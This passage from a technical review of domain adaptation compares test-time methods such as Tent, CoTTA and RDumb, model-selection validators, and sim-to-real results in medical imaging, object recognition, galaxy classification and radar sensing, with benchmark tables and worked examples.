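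On small photographs with severe artificial corruptions (CIFAR-10-C), the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new batch statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent. When a model trained on house numbers was adapted to handwritten digits, one pass of Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%, while gradient reversal, which also used the source data, reached 15.0%. When a model trained on handwritten digits was adapted to house numbers, where domain-adversarial training had also failed, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

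Normalizing with batch statistics can also remove useful information when a batch has an unusual mix of content. Suppose a feature is 1 for cars and 0 for pedestrians. In a batch that contains only cars, the mean is 1, and subtracting it gives 0 for every image. A batch of only pedestrians also gives 0 for every image, so the feature no longer distinguishes the two. A vehicle waiting at a crossing can easily record such batches.

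### How lower entropy entrenches a mistake

With two classes, let $z$ be the log-odds of the first, so that $p = \sigma(z)$. The gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p).$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes $z$ away from 0, on whichever side it already lies. Nothing in the formula depends on the correct answer.

Suppose a driving model classifies three patches of snow-covered pavement as either road ($z > 0$) or pavement ($z < 0$). It misclassifies two as road, with $z = 1$, and gets the third right, with $z = -0.3$. Tent can adjust a shift $b$ that it adds to all three $z$ values. With a step size of 1, each wrong patch raises $b$ by 0.197, and the correct one lowers it by 0.073.

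| | Probability of "road", wrong patches | Probability of "road", third patch | Average entropy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 73% | 43% | 0.62 | 2 of 3 |
| After one step ($b = 0.32$) | 79% | 50.5% | 0.57 | 3 of 3 |
| After two steps ($b = 0.76$) | 85% | 61% | 0.50 | 3 of 3 |

The objective improved at every step while the predictions got worse. The adaptation also causes errors after the snow is gone. A patch of dry pavement that the source model classified correctly, with $z = -0.5$, now has $z = 0.26$ and is classified as road.

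### CoTTA: an averaged teacher and random restoration

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoTTA, a method for data streams whose domain keeps changing. CoTTA updates all the model's weights and tries to keep errors from building up and source knowledge from being lost.

The training targets come from an averaged teacher, as in many self-training systems. After each update of the student's weights $\theta$, the teacher's weights $\theta'$ move a little towards them:

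$$\theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

The student learns to match the teacher's predicted probabilities. When the original source model is unsure about an input, CoTTA takes this as a sign of a large shift and averages the teacher's predictions over several distorted copies (32 in the experiments with small images). Finally, after each update, it returns a random selection of the student's weights $W$ to their source values $W_0$:

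$$W \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1 - M) \odot W,$$

where each entry of the mask $M$ is 1 with probability 0.01. On average, each weight goes back to its source value once every 100 updates.

Wang, Fink and colleagues ran fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10 one after another and added the parts of CoTTA one by one:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% |
| New batch statistics only | 20.4% |
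| Tent | 20.7% |
| Tent, reset at the start of each corruption | 18.6% |
| Averaged teacher | 18.3% |
| With averaged distortions | 17.4% |
| With random restoration (full CoTTA) | 16.2% |

Tent did well at first but began to deteriorate after three corruptions. With 100 classes, its error rose from 37% on the first corruption to 90% on the last. On that last corruption, the source model had an error of 41% and CoTTA 34%.

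They also ran a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes photographs on ten rounds of real fog, night, rain and snow images from the ACDC dataset. The source model averaged 56.7 mIoU, the overlap measure used for the GTA5 results. Tent averaged 52.3 and kept falling, while CoTTA averaged 58.6 and stayed at that level.

### From a video game to real weather

CoTTA's success on ACDC depended on a source model that already knew real streets. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, started from a model trained on GTA5 instead and ran it three times through each of two streams. One was ACDC. The other was Cityscapes-C, which adds computed brightness changes, fog, frost and snow to real photographs. They compared existing methods with their own, CoTICA:

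| Method | ACDC, round 1 | ACDC, round 3 | Cityscapes-C, round 1 | Cityscapes-C, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 37.7 | 37.7 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Tent | 37.6 | 36.1 | 29.0 | 28.1 |
| CoTTA | 36.6 | 35.1 | 28.1 | 27.4 |
| CoTICA | 39.9 | 39.4 | 32.7 | 32.4 |

CoTTA was worse than no adaptation from the first round and kept declining. Tent was steadier but gained almost nothing, staying within 0.6 points of the source model for two rounds and then dropping below it. One reason is that Tent was built around batch normalisation layers and, as Wang, Fink and colleagues point out, this type of transformer has only one.

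The most likely cause of CoTTA's decline is poor pseudo-labels. The GTA5 model scored 19 points lower on ACDC than the Cityscapes model, so its teacher passed on many more mistakes, and random restoration could only return the student to a poor starting point. Lee and colleagues blame CoTTA's use of the same confidence threshold for every pixel. CoTICA sets a separate threshold for each class in each image and gives more weight to classes that remain uncertain. It was the only method in the table that clearly beat the source model, though its lead shrank slightly from round to round.

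The gain from adapting on the stream is small. On ordinary Cityscapes images, CoTICA raised the GTA5 model from 46.8 to 50.5. Transformers that used self-training before deployment, while the GTA5 images were still available, scored between 68.3 and 75.9 on the same two datasets. The set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest collecting unlabelled real images in advance where possible.

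Gradual change did not make much difference either. On SHIFT, a set of simulated drives that move slowly from day to night or from clear weather to fog and rain, the source model averaged 49.4, Tent 50.0, CoTTA 50.8 and CoTICA 51.3.

### Turning the model off and on again

Press and colleagues suspected that existing tests were too short to reveal a slow collapse. They built streams of 7.5 million corrupted photographs, ten times as long as the usual benchmark, in which one corruption fades out as the next fades in. They kept the difficulty constant so that harder images could not cause a drop in accuracy.

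Against these streams they tested a deliberately simple method, RDumb, which adapts by lowering entropy and returns to the source weights every 1,000 steps. The entropy loss comes from an existing method, ETA, which ignores uncertain predictions and ones that resemble earlier predictions. EATA is ETA with a penalty that keeps the weights near their source values, much as EWC does. The table gives accuracy for the same type of network throughout:

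| Method | Usual benchmark | Long stream, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| New batch statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA performed very well on the usual benchmark but fell almost to chance on the long stream. CoTTA also collapsed, although its restoration step is meant to prevent that. EATA did not collapse with this network, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5%, below the 42.0% without adaptation and the 50.2% for RDumb.

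Resets work because the model adapts faster than it degrades. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. A reset therefore causes only a short period of poor predictions. EATA's penalty prevents collapse but is always active, even when the model should be adapting, and on the usual benchmark it lowered accuracy by two points compared with ETA.

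Press and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of collapse. In a small theoretical model and in a real network, the weights that entropy minimisation adjusts kept growing during adaptation, but the rapid growth came only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning. On the hardest streams, RDumb did worse than no adaptation for one of the nine networks tested, scoring 8.0% against 9.3%.

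*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues against periodic resets. It shows that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and argues that a fixed interval is unlikely to suit every stream and is another setting to choose. Its own method has comparable accuracy without that setting. The paper also finds that accuracy declines over long runs on drawings, paintings and other changes of style, whereas RDumb was tested only on image corruptions.

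The drop in accuracy after a reset is a serious problem for a car or a robot, which has to be reliable at all times. Still, a reset only returns the system to the source model, and a collapsed model can be far worse. The interval between resets seems to matter less. In the trial that Press and colleagues used to choose it, accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for every interval from 500 to 2,000 steps, although streams with other kinds of shift could behave differently.

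Methods on both sides of this debate still train on the model's own guesses. *Dance Across Shifts* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds images with known labels. Before deployment, an image generator produces a few images of each class. During use, the method restyles these to look like the incoming images. It combines the Fourier amplitudes of an incoming image, which carry much of its style, with the phases of a generated image, which carry much of its content. The model then trains on the restyled images with their correct labels. Zhu and colleagues report consistent gains over recent methods on the standard streams. Rendered images from the original simulator also come with labels, so they could in principle be used the same way.

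## What controlled comparisons show on real data

Researchers who propose an adaptation method usually also run the comparison that ranks it first. They choose the network, decide how long to tune each competing method, and often copy competitors' scores from older papers. In the GTA5 results, for example, it was hard to tell the effect of a method from the effect of its network. A controlled comparison gives every method the same network, number of tuning attempts and rule for choosing the final model. In these comparisons, most of the published differences between methods shrink, and some disappear.

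### DomainBed: nine methods under the same conditions

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test bed for domain generalisation, where the model trains without any data from the domain it will be tested on. A DANN can still run in this setting, but it aligns the training domains with one another instead of aligning simulated data with real data.

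For each of the test bed's seven image datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm's hyperparameters, the numbers such as $\lambda$ that are set before training. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. On five of the seven datasets they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a larger network than most earlier work had used, and distorted the training images with random crops and colour changes.

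They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings. The simplest holds back some data from each training domain and keeps the model that does best on it. Another leaves out one whole training domain at a time and measures accuracy there. The last uses labelled data from the hidden domain, which a real user wouldn't have. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the hidden domain, averaged over the seven datasets:

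| Data for choosing the settings | Plain training | MLDG | DANN | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 67.2 |
| A left-out training domain | 63.8 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |
| Labelled examples from the hidden domain | 68.9 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 69.4 |

Plain training minimises the average error on all the training domains together. No method beat it by more than one point under any rule. Under the first rule, plain training came third of nine, MLDG (the meta-learning method that holds out a domain in every step) tied for fourth, and DANN came sixth. DANN's low score in the second row comes mostly from the two datasets of digits, where its results varied widely between runs. On the other five datasets, it trailed plain training by 0.8 points.

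Plain training had improved far more than any method improved on it. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the 2017 MLDG paper reported 67.2% for plain training and 70.0% for MLDG. In DomainBed, plain training scored 85.7% and MLDG 84.8%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the bigger network, distorted images and careful tuning explain plain training's higher score, and they note that other methods might also gain from these changes.

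The selection rule strongly affects results on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is linked to its label. The link changes from domain to domain, so a network that relies on colour fails on the hidden domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which was designed for this kind of problem, looks for features on which one classifier is best in every domain. IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains, but 70.2% and 58.5% when they were chosen on the hidden domain. The better IRM model was among the 20 candidates in both cases, but it could not be identified from the training domains' data.

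### Adding unlabelled target data

DomainBed is a harsh test for DANN because it provides none of the unlabelled target data that DANN was designed to use. In 2021, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data to eight datasets of WILDS, a collection of real shifts such as tissue slides from different hospitals and animal photographs from different camera traps. They compared alignment methods, including DANN, with self-training and with pre-training on the unlabelled data. DANN did not consistently beat training on the labelled data alone, and few of the other methods did. All the shifts were between real datasets, so the result may not carry over to simulated images, where the gap in appearance is often larger.

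In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check*, published the same year, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found that algorithms differed less than earlier papers had suggested when target labels were used to choose each model. When models were chosen without target labels, the accuracy lost by picking poor models was much larger than the differences between algorithms. The scores used to choose models without target labels correlated poorly with accuracy on the target data.

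### The selection problem

A DANN's results depend strongly on at least two settings, the weight $\lambda$ on the domain loss and when training stops. In ordinary supervised learning, we would choose these settings using held-out labelled data, but here only the source data have labels. In the digit experiments by Zhao and colleagues, source accuracy kept rising while target accuracy fell, so choosing by source accuracy would have meant stopping at one of the worst moments.

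Papers select models in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. According to *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), scores for models selected by target error can't fairly be compared with scores for models selected by source error, and this difference alone can make the same method score very differently in different papers.

Reverse validation is one way to choose without target labels, and Ganin and colleagues used it for their 2016 experiments on product reviews. For each candidate value of $\lambda$ it works as follows:

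1. Split the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data, keeping 90% of each for training and holding back the rest.
2. Train a DANN on the source data with labels and the target data without.
3. Let this forward model label the target training data.
4. Train a second DANN with the domains swapped. The target inputs, with the labels from step 3, now play the part of the source, and the source inputs play the part of the unlabelled target.
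5. Measure the second model's error on the held-back source data, whose true labels are known.

The chosen value of $\lambda$ is the one with the lowest error in step 5. If the reverse model recovers the source labels, the forward model's labels on the target were probably right. Suppose two classes are equally common and a large $\lambda$ has made the forward model put every target input in class 1. The reverse model then has no class 0 examples to train on, so it gets half the source data wrong, and that value of $\lambda$ has a higher error than one that kept the classes apart.

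But reverse validation can miss a failure when the two networks' mistakes cancel. In the earlier example, the feature map matches source and target perfectly but with the labels reversed, so the forward model mislabels every target input. The second network usually starts from the first one's weights, so it begins with the same map, learns the wrong target labels, and then labels every source input correctly. Its error on the source is 0%, while the forward model's error on the target is 100%. Reverse validation also doubles the training time.

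### Validators that score a model directly

A validator is a formula that scores each trained model without using target labels. The simplest one is the error on held-out source data. Target entropy, as *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes it, picks the model that is most confident in its target predictions, so a model that confidently puts every input in one class gets a perfect score.

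InfoMax corrects for that by also rewarding variety. With $p(x)$ for the predicted class probabilities and $H$ for entropy, the score is

$$H\big(\text{average of } p(x)\big) - \text{average of } H\big(p(x)\big).$$

A model that always gives the same confident answer scores 0, while one that confidently splits the inputs evenly between two classes scores $\log 2 = 0.693$. Treating a higher score as better assumes that the classes are about equally common. In the factory where one real part in a hundred is cracked, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores 0.056, and an equally confident one that flags half of all parts as cracked scores 0.693.

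Deep embedded validation (DEV) weights the source error toward source examples that resemble the target. A separate domain classifier estimates the probability $p$ that an example came from the target, and with equal amounts of data from both domains the weight is $w = p/(1-p)$. Suppose 50% of simulated street scenes and 90% of real ones are foggy, and the rest are clear. A model with an error of 10% on clear scenes and 40% on foggy ones has a source error of 25%. A foggy scene has $p = 0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.643$ and a weight of 1.8, and a clear scene has a weight of 0.2. The weighted error is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.40 = 0.37$, which is the model's true error on the real mixture if fog has the same effect in both domains.

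DEV measures resemblance in the model's own features, which is a problem for domain-adversarial training. If a DANN aligns the domains perfectly, every example has $p = 0.5$ and a weight of 1, so DEV equals the unweighted source error. That error is zero in the example with reversed labels.

### What selection costs in medical imaging

Two studies from 2026 by one group measured the loss for a wide range of methods. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested ten adaptation algorithms and 13 validators on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of the retina. All the data are real, and the source and target datasets differ in hospital, scanner, patients or kind of imaging. Every task has two classes, such as Alzheimer's disease and no Alzheimer's disease. They trained each algorithm with three values of $\lambda$ and saved 50 checkpoints (copies of the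 model at successive points in training) per run. Eleven pairs of source and target datasets, with three to five repetitions each, produced over 80,000 checkpoints.

On one pair, two phases of an American study of Alzheimer's disease with about 400 brain scans each, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | No adaptation | DANN | All algorithms pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
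| Target labels | 88.2 | 90.0 | 93.2 |
| InfoMax | 84.2 | 87.3 | 83.2 |
| DEV-N (DEV with rescaled weights) | 80.9 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Source error | 81.2 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

Choosing the model with target labels, the DANN scored 1.8 points higher than the unadapted network, less than the spread between repetitions. Choosing with a validator instead, without target labels, lowered the DANN's score by 2.7 to 8.2 points. That put it below the 88.2% that the unadapted network could reach with target labels, but without them the unadapted network would have needed a validator too, and would have scored lower than the DANN. More candidates didn't always help, since InfoMax picked a worse model from the whole pool than from the DANN's checkpoints alone.

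Over the eleven pairs, the best checkpoint averaged 84.5%, and the one the best validator picked averaged 78.2%. The 78.2% is optimistic, because the best validator differs from pair to pair and finding it requires target labels. A network trained on labelled target data scored 87.5%.

The first figure is also inflated, because Xiong and colleagues chose the best checkpoint and measured its accuracy on the same images. In the brain-scan example, a test fold holds about 78 scans, so one more correct answer adds more than a percentage point, and the best of over a thousand checkpoints will owe part of its score to luck. Luck can't explain the whole loss, though, because the loss was 10.6 points when the model went from adults' chest X-rays to children's, with far more test images.

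No validator was consistent enough to use as a default. One of them, which measures how confident and varied the predictions are, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with true accuracy across the checkpoints of one algorithm. For another algorithm on the same pair of datasets, the correlation was −0.42, so higher scores tended to go to less accurate checkpoints. Source error ranked the checkpoints of a single algorithm fairly well on the brain scans (0.57), but the correlation fell to −0.04 when the candidates came from all the algorithms.

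A few labelled target images are enough to choose a checkpoint about as well as the best validator does. With 15 labelled brain scans, or 3% of the target images on the other tasks, the checkpoint that did best on those images averaged 78.0%. With 25 scans or 5%, it averaged 79.5%. Averaging the predictions of all the checkpoints that the validators had picked also gave 78.0%, without any labels. On one pair of X-ray datasets, however, bad models among those checkpoints pulled the combined predictions down to 55.1%, while the best validator's choice scored 74.9%. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* chooses which target examples to label, so that fewer labels are needed to tell the candidates apart.

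### Letting the candidates vote

The other study, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026), proposes a validator based on agreement. Each of the 13 existing validators selects one checkpoint from every algorithm. The method averages the selected checkpoints' predictions for each target image and uses the class with the highest average as the reference answer. It then picks the checkpoint that matches the reference answers most often, counting each class separately.

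Suppose 10 scans are labeled diseased in the reference and 90 are labeled healthy. A checkpoint that matches 8 of the 10 and 81 of the 90 scores $(0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85$. One that labels every scan healthy matches 90 of the 100 but scores only $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$.

On seven pairs of brain-scan and X-ray datasets, the checkpoint chosen this way averaged 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator, DEV-N, and 90.8% for choosing with target labels. The vote therefore closed about a third of the gap between DEV-N and choosing with target labels. A simpler vote over every checkpoint, without nominations, averaged 83.0%, so half of the gain over DEV-N came from voting and half from the nominations.

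If most algorithms match the same wrong classes, the majority-vote reference will be wrong too. Building it also takes a lot of computing time, because all the algorithms have to be trained first. On the brain scans one run took 6 to 15 hours, so nine algorithms with three values of $\lambda$ need 27 runs, or 162 to 405 hours, for each split of the data.

### What pretrained networks changed

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of adaptation method. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, summarise several studies of pre-training, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images. In one of these studies, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that the best pretrained networks, without any target data, beat the best adaptation methods of the time. On those networks, older adaptation methods did better than newer ones. No method was best on every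 benchmark, and some still made the model worse.

In a 2023 study of adaptation from synthetic to real images, Tang and Jia found that without pre-training, none of the methods they tried beat a network trained only on the synthetic images. This affects how to interpret many results on simulated data, because a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from over a million labelled photographs before adaptation begins. Training such a network as a DANN shows more about how well alignment preserves or extends that knowledge than about how well it bridges the gap from simulation alone.

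Newer networks aren't uniformly better, however. Xiong and colleagues repeated their study with four networks on the X-rays of adults and children. When they used target labels to choose the model, a ResNet-50 reached 89.7% and a more modern convolutional network 90.2%, but a vision transformer reached 86.5% and a network without convolutions or attention 79.2%. Choosing the model without those labels lowered the results by 6.1 to 10.6 points, depending on the network.

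Diniz and colleagues propose a way to pick the network before any adaptation. They pass the labelled source images through a pretrained network and compute the centre of each class in its features. For each target image they then measure the distance $d_1$ to the nearest centre and $d_2$ to the second nearest, and average

$$\frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_2}$$

over the target images. An image at distances 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.6, and one halfway between two classes scores 0. Unlike the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the score changes when source and target swap places, which suits a problem where one direction can be much harder than the other. It correlated strongly with the accuracy of published adaptation methods on four benchmarks. But it takes the nearest class to be the right one, so a network that places real knives close to simulated skateboards would get a high score.

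Available computing power also affects results. Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran common methods in *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*. SSRT, a self-training method for vision transformers, was the most accurate on the 31 classes of office objects, at 91.6%. Its accuracy dropped to 72.4% on the harder Office-Home set, with the small batches that their hardware allowed.

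### VisDA: renderings to photographs

VisDA-2017 is the standard test of adaptation from simulated to real images of objects. The source is about 152,000 renderings of 3D models in 12 classes, such as buses, horses and knives. The organisers kept the labels of the real test images on their own server and released about 55,000 labelled photographs, different from both the source and the test set, only for choosing models. Most later papers have instead used those photographs as the target and reported accuracy on them.

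Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that a DANN raised accuracy on VisDA from 48.4% to 61.9%, averaged over five runs, with the best epoch chosen using target labels. The highest scores now come from networks pre-trained on far more data. *COSMO* (2026) adapts CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and reaches 91.4% with a smaller version and 92.0% with a larger one. During adaptation it uses a model already trained on the renderings, but not the renderings themselves. Methods built on the same version of CLIP score similarly. With the smaller version, *COSMO* beats the previous best by 0.4 points on VisDA and 1.1 on Office-Home. CLIP can recognize a bus or a horse in a photograph before any training on the renderings, so the rise from 62% to 92% mostly reflects pre-training and is weak evidence about alignment.

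### Simulated galaxies and a real sky survey

VisDA's object categories appear in many online photographs, which can be used to pretrain models. Scientific measurements often have no comparable pretrained model, and labels are scarce, so simulation matters more for them.

Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *From Simulations to Surveys*, trained a network to sort galaxies into ellipticals, spirals and irregulars. The source was 3,232 galaxies from TNG50, a simulation of how galaxies form, which rotations and mirror images turned into 25,856 pictures. The target was 6,416 real images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, with labels from the volunteers of the Galaxy Zoo project. The labels serve for testing. (The abstract that Brauer and colleagues posted on the workshop's website names another survey, DESI, but the data section of the paper describes the Sloan images.)

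One study compared a DANN with losses such as MMD and optimal transport, which compute the distance between the features of simulated and real galaxies. The version that did best adds a penalty on the simulated galaxies furthest from any real one, so that training concentrates on the worst matches.

| Method | Accuracy on real galaxies | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.8% | 0.298 |
| DANN | 86.5% | n/a |
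| Distance loss with learned weights | 87.3% | 0.626 |

The macro F1 score weights every class equally, however rare. It is much lower than the accuracy because spirals dominate the real sample, and Brauer and colleagues list the rare irregular galaxies as an unsolved problem.

The 40-point gain probably overstates the benefit of adaptation. The network without adaptation was unstable and stopped training early, and its 46.8% is a poor score on a sample made up mostly of one class. The best result is the peak during training, at epoch 197, which can't be identified without the target labels. Brauer and colleagues report one score per method, without repeated runs, so the 0.8-point difference between the best method and the DANN doesn't show which is better.

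The workshop abstract supports this caution. With a small convolutional network and a fixed weight of 0.1 on the alignment loss, MMD did best, ahead of optimal transport and the DANN, and the gain over no adaptation was 13.4 points. All the methods peaked early in training. The size of the gain and the order of the methods both changed between two versions of the same project. In the later version, a classifier could no longer distinguish simulated from real features after adaptation, but the abstract notes that measures of the gap between domains correlated only weakly with accuracy.

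### Radar that looks into soil

Ground-penetrating radar can estimate how wet soil is, because water slows radar waves. The property that the network predicts is permittivity, which was between about 4 and 14 in the field tests and rises with moisture. *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing* compares a network trained only on simulated scans with a DANN that also gets the real scans without labels. The correlation in the table is between predicted and measured permittivity, and the error is the root mean square error:

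| Test | Simulated scans | Real scans | Correlation, simulation only | Correlation, DANN | Error, simulation only | Error, DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil in the laboratory | 15,675 | 150 | 0.493 | 0.798 | 9.29 | 8.87 |
| Soil under wood shavings, laboratory | 49,680 | 900 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 1.51 | 2.45 |
| Bare soil outdoors | 10,092 | 1,100 | 0.892 | 0.922 | 1.92 | 2.21 |
| Soil under wood chips, outdoors | 77,760 | 1,100 | 0.827 | 0.678 | 3.30 | 4.76 |
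| Soil under leaves, outdoors | 77,760 | 1,100 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 3.10 | 2.93 |

The DANN raised the correlation in three of the five tests and reduced the error in only two. In the first test, both networks underestimated permittivity by about 9, so their average estimate was below zero, which is impossible for soil. The study uses correlation as the main measure because a simple calibration can remove a constant error, but that calibration needs real measurements, which are target labels.

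The correlation is computed over daily averages of outdoor scans from only 11 days, including one very wet day after rain, so a single day can change it a lot. The study reports one set of results for each network, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Calibrating the simulated radar to match the real instrument, which the researchers had done before these tests, helped more than the DANN did. On bare soil outdoors, the network trained only on uncalibrated simulations had a correlation of 0.471. The DANN raised it to 0.822, and calibration without the DANN raised it to 0.892. The DANN left the error at 4.11, while calibration cut it to 1.92.

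The study's own methods add two ideas to the DANN. One makes the network reconstruct the radar signal from its features, which keeps alignment from discarding the parts of the signal that depend on moisture. The other estimates one property at a time and discards simulated scans that don't fit the estimates so far. In every row of the table, at least one of these variants had a higher correlation than the plain DANN. Under wood chips, where the plain DANN did worse than no adaptation, the best variant reached 0.975. But four of the five variants each performed best in at least one of the outdoor and laboratory tests, so someone with a new field and no moisture sensor would have to guess which one to use.

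### Gestures and body movements

Klein, Ahmadi and Alaee (2025), in *Simulation-Based Radar Gesture Recognition Using Domain Adversarial Training*, animated 3D hands in the graphics program Blender, computed the radar echoes by ray tracing, and used domain-adversarial training to adapt to real recordings. They report that this training can improve recognition on real data. *G3R* (2024) focused on the generated data instead, producing radar signals from ordinary videos of people making gestures. A model trained only on those signals came within 4.25 percentage points of one trained on real radar data. Better generated data may therefore leave little for adaptation to improve.

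Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) give more complete figures in *Dual-Attention and Adversarial Transfer Networks for Sim-to-Real Cross-Orientation Wireless Sensing*. Their system recognises whether a person is stepping, falling, sitting down or kicking from how the body disturbs a radio signal. The signal changes with the direction the person faces, and recording every action from every direction takes a lot of work, so they filmed three volunteers from one direction with a depth camera, rotated the recorded bodies in software and simulated the signal. This turned 10 videos into 3,000 training examples. They tested the system on 480 real recordings of three other people facing four directions.

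Du and colleagues' network, trained only on simulation, was right on 88.33% of the real recordings. They then adapted it with 16 unlabeled real recordings in the style of ADDA, using a separate feature extractor for the real data. Accuracy rose to 95%, or 32 more correct answers out of 480. The three competing networks, retrained on the same simulated data, reached 84.38% at best. The fair comparison is between these results and the 88.33%, since Du and colleagues describe no adaptation step for the competitors.

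These results come from single runs on three people in one room, and a domain classifier with only 16 real examples can easily memorise them. The gain is still plausible, because the simulator was already good and the four classes were equally common in the test, and alignment is least likely to fail under those conditions. Five repetitions with a different 16 recordings each time would show whether the last seven points are reliable, and would take very little compute on a dataset this small.
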